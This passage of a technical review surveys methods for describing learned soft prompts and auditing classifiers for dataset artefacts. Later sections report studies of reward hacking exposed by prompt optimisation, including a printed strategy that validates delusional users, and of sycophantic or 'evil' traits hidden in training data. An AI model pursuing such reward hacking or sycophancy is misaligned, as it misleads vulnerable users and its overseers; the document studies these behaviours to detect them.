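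However, the outputs matched the tasks only loosely. One for AGNews listed 13 topics, including fashion, travel and gadgets, and four of the 13 were the correct labels. One for SST-2 was about the effect of positive and negative experiences on mental health, and another was about the positive impact of social media. Both contain the two SST-2 labels, but neither describes a classification task. Ramati and colleagues print nine outputs, each from a different pair of layers. Running an untrained prompt through the same nine pairs would show how often the label words appear by chance.

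We would also expect label words from a prompt that contains no description of its task, because training rewards the vectors for making the correct label more probable as the next token. A prompt that only made "World", "Business" and "Sports" more likely in any context would produce a list of them when patched into an empty text. The trials show that the words came from the learned prompt, but they can't show whether the prompt represents the task or only makes the labels more likely.

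### Using the description as a prompt

If a description captures what a learned prompt does, it might be able to do the same job. Ramati and colleagues tried this with three descriptions that they considered accurate:

| Dataset | Description | Accuracy with the learned prompt | Accuracy with the description | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" | 95% | 8.4% | 25% |
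| SST-2 | "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral" | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Subj | a sentence explaining that "subjective" refers to opinions or feelings, not facts | 96% | 62% | 50% |

The AGNews result is below the 25% or so that a model would get by guessing, so it doesn't show that the description lacks information about the topics. The description is only a list, with no instruction to choose from it, so the model probably often wrote something other than a label. The SST-2 description has a similar but smaller flaw, because it also offers "neutral".

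Ramati and colleagues reply that they never meant the descriptions to replace the learned prompts, and that the descriptions don't necessarily lead the model to produce labels. This is a fair answer, because a description like "The prompt associates nobody with contradiction" could be true and useful but still make a poor instruction.

An unfaithful description can also pass the test. A capable model given a plain instruction to label sentence pairs may do well because it learned about entailment elsewhere, so its accuracy would be no evidence of how the learned prompt produces its answers.

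Comparing individual predictions would be more informative than comparing accuracy. If the learned prompt and the description each get 90% of SNLI pairs right and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs and both are wrong on 1%. With three labels, they would give the same wrong answer on perhaps half of that 1%, so their labels would match on about 81.5% of pairs. A description that captured the prompt's rule should give the same label as the prompt on nearly all pairs, including those the prompt gets wrong. The most informative pairs would be those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "Nobody is in a pool" with the closed hotel pool.

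Ramati and colleagues leave a causal test to others. It would involve changing the description, converting it back into a learned prompt, and checking whether the model's performance changes. InSPEcT cannot convert text back into vectors.

### Choosing among 1,024 pairs of layers

Most pairs of layers yield nonsense, so Kongsomjit and colleagues looked for the best of the 1,024 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B by scoring the outputs against the known labels or task descriptions. This search took about 25 minutes per dataset.

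Such a search can find a good description where there is nothing to find. Suppose a pair of layers that conveys no information about the prompt still produces the right labels once in a thousand tries. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1024} \approx 64\%.$$

Neighbouring layers give similar outputs, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, the best of 1,024 outputs is much weaker evidence than a single output from a pair chosen in advance.

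Kongsomjit and colleagues also used a large collection of synthetic classification tasks, choosing a pair on some and testing it on others. The descriptions of the test prompts contained none of the correct labels. One of these prompts sorted sentences into drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar. InSPEcT described it as identifying whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text, which is one of the example tasks in the target prompt. The description is fluent and plausible, and only someone who already knew the task could tell it was wrong.

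A score of zero may underrate InSPEcT. The pair was chosen using only 50 examples from the collection's training set, to save computing time, and was then applied to every test prompt, although the best pair may differ between tasks. InSPEcT's perfect Class Rates on SST-2, Subj and AGNews seem to come from a separate search on each dataset, which an auditor couldn't do with an unfamiliar prompt.

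### A translator for learned prompts

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoid the search by training a *translator* for classification prompts. The translator is a copy of the language model that takes a learned prompt's vectors as input and writes a text about them.

1. Use another language model to write 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software, and 100 sentences per label.
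2. Train a prompt of 20 vectors on each dataset.
3. Pair each learned prompt with a text that lists its five labels.
4. Train the translator to write the list when it receives the vectors, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing.

On the test pairs, the translator's output contained 80% of the correct labels, compared with 0% for InSPEcT. For the prompt about instruments, it listed all five instruments and added harp, cello and banjo. On TREC, a real dataset where InSPEcT had struggled, the translator found 83% of the labels, compared with 16% for InSPEcT.

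This is good evidence that learned prompts contain more readable information than InSPEcT extracts. But some of the 80% may come from guessing. The labels in each dataset are related, so a translator that detected only the topic "musical instruments" could get most of the labels right by listing the most common instruments.

A second translator covers a wider range of language tasks. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained it on learned prompts for 539 tasks from a public collection, paired with the tasks' written instructions, and tested it on 96 others by using its descriptions as prompts. They compared the resulting answers with the correct ones using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and takes order into account. The learned prompts averaged about 0.7. The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, or 32% of the learned prompts' score, and InSPEcT's scored 13% of it. For the translator, they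 generated ten descriptions per task and kept the one that worked best on the training examples.

The original human-written instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, roughly a third of the learned prompts' average, so even a correct statement of the task leaves most of a learned prompt's advantage unexplained. The translator may therefore have stated the task correctly despite the 32% figure. The unexplained advantage may come partly from the exact format of the answers, the habits of the people who wrote them, and shortcuts.

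The translator also makes errors that are hard to spot, because its wrong descriptions can be as fluent and detailed as its correct ones. It described an SST-5 prompt, trained on film reviews, as one that sorts messages into invitations, calls for retweets and other information, and a Subj prompt as one for Amazon food reviews.

Even a perfect description of a prompt may not match the classifier's behaviour. One learned prompt was meant to distinguish pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. The first translator listed exactly those five labels, but the classifier was right only 41% of the time. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may encode the right instruction but the model is too small to follow it. If so, someone reading the description would learn the prompt's intended task but not that the classifier usually fails at it.

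They stress that their general translator learned to write *what* the task is but had no chance to learn *how* a prompt solves it, because its training texts describe only the task. If someone trained one prompt on SNLI and another on a version without the artefacts, both prompts would come with the same task description, so training would reward the translator for ignoring the difference that an auditor wants to find.

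One proposed solution is to build tasks from known steps, such as counting how often a negative word appears, and to describe those steps in the training texts. For artefacts, one could plant a different shortcut in each dataset and name it in the corresponding text. The translator would still need testing on kinds of shortcut absent from its training data.

### Knowledge from the describing model

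A describing model can also fill gaps with associations learned in training. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, show this with unusual colours. They run a model on a text about purple broccoli, copy the representation of "broccoli", and patch it into a question about whether the colour is green or purple. The model answers green. Across four models, including the LLaMA2-7B-Chat that Ramati and colleagues used, answers were on average 18.84% less faithful for objects with a strong usual colour than for other objects.

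Their correction compares the patched run with a second run in which the ordinary word "broccoli" takes the place of the patched representation. The second run shows what the model answers from habit. For each possible next token *y*, the corrected score is

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{patched}}(y) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{habit}}(y),$$

where ℓ is the score from the model's output layer and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose "green" scores 3 in both runs, while "purple" scores 2.4 in the patched run and 1 in the other. Without a correction, green wins. With α at 1, green still has 3 but purple rises to 2 × 2.4 − 1 = 3.8. The correction improved faithfulness by up to 33% in relative terms.

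*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* raises the broader objection that many tests of description methods don't require *privileged* information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. On six kinds of fact, a Llama model given only the original text and the question averaged 64%. A describing model trained to interpret hidden representations also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. A describing model could therefore do well on these tests by working out what the original text was and answering from its own knowledge.

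A learned prompt avoids part of this objection, because it usually has no original text to recover. The part about the describing model's own knowledge still applies in full. The study tested this by training a model on biographies of invented people and then asking a describing model about them. When the people's favourite foods, sports and so on were also invented, both description methods scored zero. In another version, the attributes were real but shuffled, so a person's name was no longer a clue to their country or tastes. The describing model's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the trained model had learned.

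In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the biographies. Given representations from a model that had never seen them, it still named the right favourite food in 38% of cases with Patchscopes and 45% with the trained method. This result is more worrying for an auditor, because the describing model attributed facts to the other model that the other model had never learned.

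In InSPEcT, the same model uses the learned prompt and describes it. Lists of SNLI's artefacts have been public since 2018, years before the LLaMA models used in the experiments were released, so the models' training text may well have included those lists. If the patched representations convey only that the task is NLI, the model could add "negation suggests contradiction" from memory, much as it supplied Diana's dates.

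The description would then name a real artefact of SNLI even if this prompt didn't use it. Memory could also explain why biased words became more frequent in the SNLI descriptions during training, since the model may recognise the task more easily as the prompt improves. Subtracting the counts for untrained prompts doesn't correct for this, because an untrained prompt doesn't identify the task.

A simple check is to ask the same model, in ordinary words and without a learned prompt, which features predict each label in NLI. If the model names an artefact just as often without the prompt, finding that artefact in a description is little evidence that the prompt uses it. Gong and colleagues' correction could use this question as its second run, but the subtraction would also hide a well-known artefact that the prompt does use.

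Reversing an artefact would separate the two explanations better. An experimenter could add many pairs like the one about the closed hotel pool to the training data, until "nobody" predicted entailment, and then train new prompts on the altered data. If the new prompts' descriptions linked "nobody" with entailment, the published lists could not be the source of that link.

### Explainers trained to read hidden representations

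The evidence against privileged information comes mostly from small models and from methods with little or no training for the purpose. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden representations. They then repeated the test with shuffled biographies, using oracles that had never seen the biographies or any representations from a model that had.

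In open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained describing model to about 14% for the oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The facts existed only in the weights of the model under study, so the oracles must have recovered at least some privileged information. Most answers were still wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

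Repeated sampling can filter out some of these errors. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned to hide a secret word. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted a word only if at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases met that standard. This supports combining many descriptions of a learned prompt, but it may not remove habitual errors, such as calling broccoli green, because the model may well repeat them in every sample.

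Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) come closest to addressing reliance in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", removed the hint, and recorded whether the answer changed. They trained a copy of the model to predict the result. The trained copy's explanation was exactly right for 83.4% of test questions, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training and 8.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B. The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases.

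InSPEcT also relies on a model that wasn't trained to explain, so the 8.9% is a reason for caution about its descriptions. The 83.4% shows that training on the results of actual interventions can help a great deal. But the explainer in this experiment read the question and the hint as text, so the result doesn't show that hidden representations contain the answer. The Qwen copy's advantage over Llama also need not involve introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes such advantages to a model already working in its own representation space, which another model has to learn. An auditor can use the advantage whatever its cause, but Li and colleagues say that high-stakes uses require checking the explanations with more rigorous methods.

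Results on hidden representations from November 2026 are less encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) study a pair of models in which one turns a representation into text and the other tries to rebuild the representation from that text. In one test, a judge had to tell from the text whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests didn't help here. They also cite a finding that several methods based on hidden representations were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour.

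Bazzani and Mossing suggest that representations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. Reliance on "nobody" is this kind of information, because it concerns how removing the word affects the prediction. A learned prompt may be a better place to look than the representation of one input, because its vectors apply to every input and, together with the fixed model, determine all the classifier's predictions. But the prompt may hold the information in a form that no describing model can put into words.

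Being able to rebuild a representation from a text doesn't make the text faithful either. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify a representation while being wrong about what it does. Words such as "outside" and "sleeping" could help distinguish an SNLI prompt from a prompt for news topics even if the classifier ignored them.

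InSPEcT's causal test does not convert text back into vectors. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment that includes this step. Anthropic researchers took a description of Claude's internal state partway through a rhyming couplet, and the description indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

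A similar experiment could delete the link between "nobody" and contradiction from the description of an SNLI prompt and apply the resulting change to the prompt's vectors. If the description was faithful, predictions should change mainly for sentences with "nobody". The experimenter would also have to make the same change to a prompt trained without the artefact because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a model may respond to such an edit as it would to a new instruction. In that case, predictions would change with both prompts.

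## Finding an artefact that nobody has listed

The SNLI experiment counted only words from a published list, so a description that linked colour words to the neutral label would not have raised the count, even if the link was real. This kind of check can confirm a suspicion, but a developer with a new dataset has no such list.

The auditor could extend the count to every word, rank the words by how much more often they occur in descriptions of trained prompts than in descriptions of untrained ones, then read the top of the ranking. But among thousands of words, some would rank high by chance and others because the dataset is about people in photos, so the auditor would have to judge which ones are artefacts.

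### Planted artefacts in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much harder it is to find an unknown artefact than to check for a known one. They imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of some images. To recreate this situation, they used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images of only one class.

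Before testing any explanation, they measured reliance directly. They added the tag to untagged images that the network had not assigned to the tagged class, then calculated the share that switched to that class. They called a network reliant if this share was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every artefact and every class.

They then tried three kinds of explanation. Heat maps mark the parts of an image that most affect the output. Concept scores measure how much the output depends on a concept the user has defined. Influence rankings list the training images that contributed most to a prediction.

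On images with the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it, often even for networks that didn't rely on it. For the simplest heat maps of the dog photos, the average similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag was 0.71 for reliant networks and 0.76 for normal ones, where 1 means identical. Heat maps and concept scores also worked poorly for the blur, even when the auditor knew about it.

A heat map can't highlight the tag in images that don't contain it. Most of the maps still differed between networks that relied on the tag and normal networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four heat-map methods on hand X-rays. But the engineer has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and a slightly unusual map doesn't show that the network relies on a hospital tag.

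Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the conditions came with a warning about possible artefacts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Reliant network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Reliant network, warning |
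|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered their rating of the network that relied on the artefact from 4 to 3, which is only the middle of the scale. Influence rankings lowered the rating of the normal network just as much. The median rating fell below 3 only for people who had concept scores and knew what to look for.

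The result is from 2022 and covers only images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the artefact is unknown, and reached the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test on text by Bastings and colleagues (2021), in which the success of heat maps depended on the task and the artefact.

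An unlisted artefact is hard to find partly because a heat map requires an input that contains the artefact, and a concept score requires the auditor to supply the concept. A description of a learned prompt requires neither, because the prompt is the same for every input. The auditor then has to decide which of many possible descriptions to believe.

### Choosing a description by its loss

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, addresses this problem by testing how well each description works on the training data. It asks the model about the learned vectors directly, without patching, and leaves them where they were during training, in place of the *system prompt* (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

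1. Train a prompt of 128 vectors on the dataset, with the model fixed.
2. Ask the same model to repeat its system prompt. One of the four questions is "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else."
3. Sample 16 possible opening sentences for each of four empty texts, which gives 64 candidates.
4. Remove the vectors. Put each candidate in the system prompt as ordinary words, and measure the loss on the same 256 training examples.
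5. Keep the four candidates with the lowest loss and sample 16 possible next sentences for each. Repeat for up to 12 rounds, then return the text with the lowest loss from any round.

Direct questions often fail, as they did for the vision-language model that kept detecting objects. The model here also sometimes repeated the question or gave a stock answer such as "You are a helpful assistant". SALVE can use the loss to discard these failures without access to the right answer.

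Hu and colleagues designed SALVE for *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard demonstration, one model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random numbers. A second model trained on those numbers may come to prefer cats too, although a person reading the numbers sees nothing about animals.

The loss is well suited to such data. Suppose the model wrote each response *y* to a query *x* under a hidden instruction $s^*$. The expected loss of any other text $s$ is

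$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big)}_{\text{the same for every } s} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)}_{\text{zero when } s \text{ has the same effect as } s^*}.$$

The first term is the randomness in the responses. The second measures how much the model's responses under $s$ differ from those under $s^*$, and can't be negative. So with unlimited data, no text can have a lower loss than the hidden instruction. In practice this holds only approximately, because real datasets are finite and the researchers filtered out badly formatted responses.

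A count of biased words has no such standard. It needs a list of words, and a description containing "nobody" gets the same credit for that word whether the rest of it is sensible or absurd. The loss measures the whole description, and the auditor doesn't have to guess what it should contain. The auditor can also measure the loss on new examples to check that a description chosen from hundreds of candidates didn't score well by chance.

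### Animals in number sequences

The main test used four datasets of 10,000 number sequences, which Qwen2.5-7B had written under instructions to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Hu and colleagues ran every method five times on each dataset:

| Method | Loss on new examples | Texts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0.523 | |
| The hidden instruction itself | 0.410 | |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
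| SALVE, choosing among complete texts instead of single sentences | 0.441 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also has the model describe a learned prompt | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| Three searches for the best sequence of tokens | 0.452 to 0.470 | 0 of 20 each |
| Three searches that also favour fluent text | 0.511 to 0.558 | 0 of 20 each |
| A language model that proposes prompts after seeing examples and scores | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

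One text from the cat data described "a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats". The three successful methods put a learned prompt into words, while the seven that never named the animal work directly on text. They therefore succeeded in this test mostly because of the learned prompt and the question about it, and the sentence-by-sentence search added little.

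The table also shows that a low loss does not guarantee a readable description. The best token search produced gibberish, yet it closed 63% of the gap between no prompt and the hidden instruction, compared with 76% for SALVE. The loss is useful for choosing among descriptions that a language model has written in plain language.

Fluent texts can also be wrong. On the owl data, LARGO's best text was about an assistant inspired by "the beauty and elegance of cats". An auditor who read it would learn that the data carried a love of some animal, but would look for cats instead of owls.

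The learned prompt mattered less when the pattern was visible in the text. Hu and colleagues created another dataset with an instruction to write only numbers made up of the digits 6 and 7. The language model that proposed prompts, which had failed on all 20 animal runs, identified this rule in all five runs. SNLI's artefacts are closer to this case, since anyone can see the word "nobody" and count the labels that go with it.

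### An auditor and a judge

A program can check whether a text contains "cat", but broader traits require judgement. Hu and colleagues therefore tested SALVE on preference data, which consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They scored 740,000 ordinary pairs by how much a hidden instruction increased a small model's preference for the answer marked as better. The instruction was either to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user whatever the facts, or to be evil. They kept the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores. These pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them makes other models more sycophantic or more harmful.

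They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. A language model acting as an auditor then read each resulting text without knowing the trait and made five predictions about how training on the data would change a model. A separate judge marked whether any of the five matched a description of the true trait. They repeated this ten times for each text, and the score is the share of attempts with a match.

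The average score was 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.74 for the evil trait. These scores are hard to interpret without a control, because the auditor gets five guesses and the judge was told to be charitable. The control applied SALVE to 25,000 randomly chosen pairs. All 15 texts scored 0 for the evil trait, and 13 scored 0 for sycophancy. One of the two exceptions was an empty text, which scored 0.4. The auditor evidently guesses sycophancy fairly often when it has no evidence, so this kind of control is essential for any trait that people already expect to find.

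Individual runs were unreliable, so a developer who ran SALVE once would often have missed the trait. The three sycophancy texts from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.0, 0.1 and 0.8, and those from Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9, 0.0 and 0.0.

The texts also contain invented details. In one from the sycophancy data, a promise to give only compliments is followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs." The loss doesn't reliably remove such sentences, because an irrelevant remark may hardly change the model's predictions. The describing model's own tendencies also affect the texts. In a test on harmful training data written in code, Gemma's texts were often refusals to help with harmful requests, which hinted at the right subject but described the opposite of what the data taught.

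### When the best-fitting text omits the trait

In the animal datasets, there was a true instruction for SALVE to find. Hu and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which they produced the preference by adding a vector to the model's hidden representations. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a text that named the animal. In another 36, such a text was among the candidates, but the search selected one with a lower loss. Selecting by loss can therefore discard a true statement about a trait because a more general text fits the data better.

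Mixing in unrelated numbers had a similar effect. As the share of data with the animal preference fell, SALVE named the animal less often. It generally stopped naming it at about the point where training on the mixture no longer changed a model's preferences. This is reassuring for an auditor who cares only about effects large enough to alter behaviour. But Hu and colleagues warn that a single text may capture only a dataset's strongest effect, and all their main tests used data built to contain an effect.

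SALVE also identified the animal from number data that gave two Llama models almost no new preference after standard training. SALVE therefore finds what a prompt can learn from the data, which a particular classifier may not have learned.

### Asking about a single learned word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest possible learned prompt, a single vector that acts as a new word. They kept the model, Gemma-3-4B, fixed and trained the vector inside requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", paired with example answers that all shared a trait, such as being short, flattering or wrong. They then asked the model what the word meant.

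They warn that such descriptions may be unrelated to the word or made up, so they tested each one by substituting it for the word. The scores below show what share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each version closed. The longer descriptions are another model's summaries of Gemma's answers to 12 questions.

| Trait | Learned word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
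|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven traits | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions worked well on average, but a description can score highly without being accurate. The one for wrong answers includes advice to use misspellings and random strings of characters. Following this advice produces wrong answers, but the training examples were not random strings.

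Frequent use of "like" is the trait closest to a dataset artefact because it concerns a single word, and its score for a longer description is one of the two lowest. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the summarising model achieved even this partial success by inferring the trait from how often Gemma wrote "like" in its answers, not from anything Gemma described about the habit. The SNLI word counts are ambiguous in the same way, because a prompt could make the model write "sleeping" more often without making it describe a rule about the word.

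The one-word synonyms for this trait were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". They have nothing to do with "like", but training had started from the vector for "single". A description may therefore partly reflect the starting point, as with nearest-word projection. An auditor could train from several starting words and ignore any part of the description that changes with them.

Some true descriptions look like errors. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of their word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". When they then asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Responses from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also became much shorter. They call such words *machine-only synonyms*. A human reader would probably dismiss an equally odd word in an SNLI description, which is a reason to test descriptions as well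 as read them.

### Prompts that are text from the start

Another way to avoid translating vectors is to have a language model write and revise the prompt in words. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) does this with an existing method called GEPA. One model attempts tasks under the current prompt. A second, stronger model reads the attempts and their scores, then writes a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt as a candidate if it scores higher on the same tasks. Unlike the nonsensical prompts of Patel and colleagues, GEPA's prompts are readable, because a language model writes them as instructions.

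They applied GEPA to tasks with flawed scoring to see whether the prompts would reveal *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. One task comes close to a label artefact. It uses multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as an "answer" field in the question's metadata. The scoring rewards the hinted answer on those questions and the correct answer on the rest.

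Most prompts that led to frequent hacking contained an explicit description of the strategy, more consistently than did the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same flawed scores. Biddulph (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, prints an example from a task that rewards agreeing with the delusions of trusting users. The prompt divides users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer" and lists the signs of each. It then instructs the model to debunk the Skeptic's ideas and validate the Believer's, which a reader can recognise as wrong without a list of known flaws.

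Text is also easy to test by deleting parts of it. When Biddulph and Carroll had a model remove the sentences that described the hack, hacking fell and performance on the intended goal improved. In rare cases, the remaining text still encouraged hacking indirectly.

In most of these runs, the second model was explicitly asked to look for reward-hacking strategies, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. Even without this request, the prompts were more revealing than the written reasoning, according to an appendix. But the request, like the SNLI question, presupposes that there is something to find.

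The more serious limit is that a learned prompt doesn't need to include instructions for what the model already does. In an early version of one task, the scoring rewarded answers without self-criticism, but the model rarely criticised itself anyway, so the optimised prompts didn't need an instruction against it. Likewise, a model that already associates "nobody" with contradiction could use this shortcut even if the prompt never mentions it.

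### From hidden traits to label artefacts

None of these methods has yet faced a classifier that relies on an artefact like SNLI's, and two differences would make that case harder.

One difficulty is that artefacts are sparse. Every number sequence in the animal data came from a model with the preference, and each contained many tokens that could carry a trace of it. An SNLI example has only one label, and only about 0.4% of hypotheses contain "nobody", so about one of the 256 examples that SALVE uses for scoring would have the word. If a sentence about "nobody" in the prompt raised the probability of the correct label on that example from 0.5 to 1, it would lower the average loss by 0.69/256, or less than 0.003. A slightly better wording of the general instruction could easily lower it more, so the search might not keep the sentence.

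Scoring on more examples would reduce the noise, but texts with better general wording could still score higher than texts that mention the artefact. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the data and finding a separate text for each part, which could help if one part contained many examples with the same artefact. One could also keep a correct statement of the NLI task as the first sentence and search only for additions that lower the loss further.

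An artefact also usually agrees with the correct answer, unlike the hint in the multiple-choice task. That hint conflicts with the correct answer on half the questions, so only a prompt that mentions it can earn full reward. In SNLI, the correct rule and the shortcut agree on nearly all the pairs with "nobody", so a prompt that describes either would fit those pairs about equally well.

The search could instead aim to reproduce the classifier's labels, including its errors. An auditor would run the learned prompt on a large set of sentence pairs, record the label probabilities, and look for the text that best reproduces them. The expected loss is lowest for a text that makes the model behave as the learned prompt does, by the same argument as for the hidden instruction. The set would need to include pairs on which the shortcut fails, like the one about the closed hotel pool. This would also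 work if the auditor had never seen the prompt's training data. But there may be no text that reproduces the prompt's behaviour, and even a close match wouldn't prove that the text is faithful.

### The missing experiment

Adebayo and colleagues' design would suit learned prompts well. An experimenter could start from the filtered NLI data of Wu and colleagues, so that SNLI's own artefacts don't mask the planted one. The planted artefact should leave the correct label unchanged and appear on no published list. Starting a hypothesis with "Indeed" would meet both conditions, as in "Indeed, the pets are sitting on a couch."

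For the test group, the experimenter adds "Indeed" to a share of the contradictions, perhaps 10% in one version and 50% in another. For the control group, the experimenter adds it to the same number of hypotheses, spread evenly over the three labels. The two datasets then have the same subject matter and nearly the same vocabulary, so a difference between the groups' descriptions must come from the word's association with the label.

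Next, the experimenter trains 20 prompts on each dataset and measures how much each prompt relies on the shortcut. As with the hospital tag, the experimenter adds "Indeed" to test pairs that the classifier does not label as contradictions and records how many it then labels as contradictions. This measurement is needed because some prompts may never learn the shortcut, and a description of those prompts would be correct to omit it.

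Readers see a set of descriptions for one prompt at a time, without knowing the artefact or which group the prompt belongs to. For each prompt, they list up to five suspected rules, each with a cue and a label, and a judge checks whether any of them links "Indeed" with contradiction. Suppose they find the rule for 12 of the 20 test prompts and wrongly report it for one of the 20 controls. Counting each prompt once, a difference at least this large in favour of the test prompts would occur by chance in about one in 4,600 experiments.

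Two comparisons would show whether the learned prompt is what helps readers find the artefact. Some readers should get descriptions that the model wrote without any learned prompt, the control used in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*. Others should get the training data and a ranking of words by *z*-statistic. The ranking would put "Indeed" near the top, so descriptions could hardly do better for single words. Descriptions would be more useful for an artefact spread over many words, such as a more formal style in the contradictions, or when the prompt's training data is unavailable.

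## Testing reliance by editing inputs, and repairing the classifier

### Two classifiers with the same predictive bias

The SNLI experiment linked descriptions to predictions through predictive bias, which measures whether a classifier predicts a label too often for examples with a certain word. But a classifier can rely on a word and still have no predictive bias for it. In the example that Ramati and colleagues give, 65% of the examples with "outside" are entailments. Suppose there are 1,000 such examples, and two classifiers label them as follows:

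| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Entailments that it labels entailment | 615 of 650 | 510 of 650 |
| Other pairs that it labels entailment | 35 of 350 (10%) | 140 of 350 (40%) |
| All pairs that it labels entailment | 650 | 650 |
| Predictive bias | 0 | 0 |

B wrongly answers entailment 140 times and misses 140 true entailments, so its total number of entailment answers still matches the true total. The difference between the classifiers appears only in the 350 pairs where "outside" points to the wrong label. B answers entailment four times as often as A on those pairs.

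B might still wrongly answer entailment just as often when the word is absent. Checking this requires pairs without "outside" whose correct label is neutral or contradiction. If both classifiers wrongly answer entailment for 10% of those pairs, then A's error rate is the same with or without the word, while B's rises from 10% to 40% when the word is present, so only B shows signs of relying on it.

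Like the Easy and Hard parts of SNLI, the subsets in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) come from ordinary test sets, but they are divided by whether rules based on known cues give the right answer. They therefore don't introduce a new kind of text, unlike HANS, which uses template sentences.

These comparisons still use different sentences on each side. In pairs with "outside", the two sentences may also share more words, and B may be responding to that overlap. A *counterfactual edit* addresses this by removing the feature from one sentence pair with as few changes as possible, while keeping the correct label the same. If the prediction changes, the feature is the likely cause.

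### From candidate rules to edited sentences

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built an automatic procedure based on such edits. They tested it on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, training all the weights on MultiNLI. The procedure takes its candidate features from the training data and uses no descriptions of the classifier.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern in words and as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One such rule checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.
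2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrites faulty code. After the removal of duplicates, 172 of the original 625 candidates remained.
3. A statistical test selects rules that are associated with a label. The association must appear in one part of the examples and again in a separate part. The ten best rules go forward.
4. The procedure compares the classifier's errors with and without the feature, as in the example of A and B.
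5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the feature, and the procedure measures how the classifier's predictions change.

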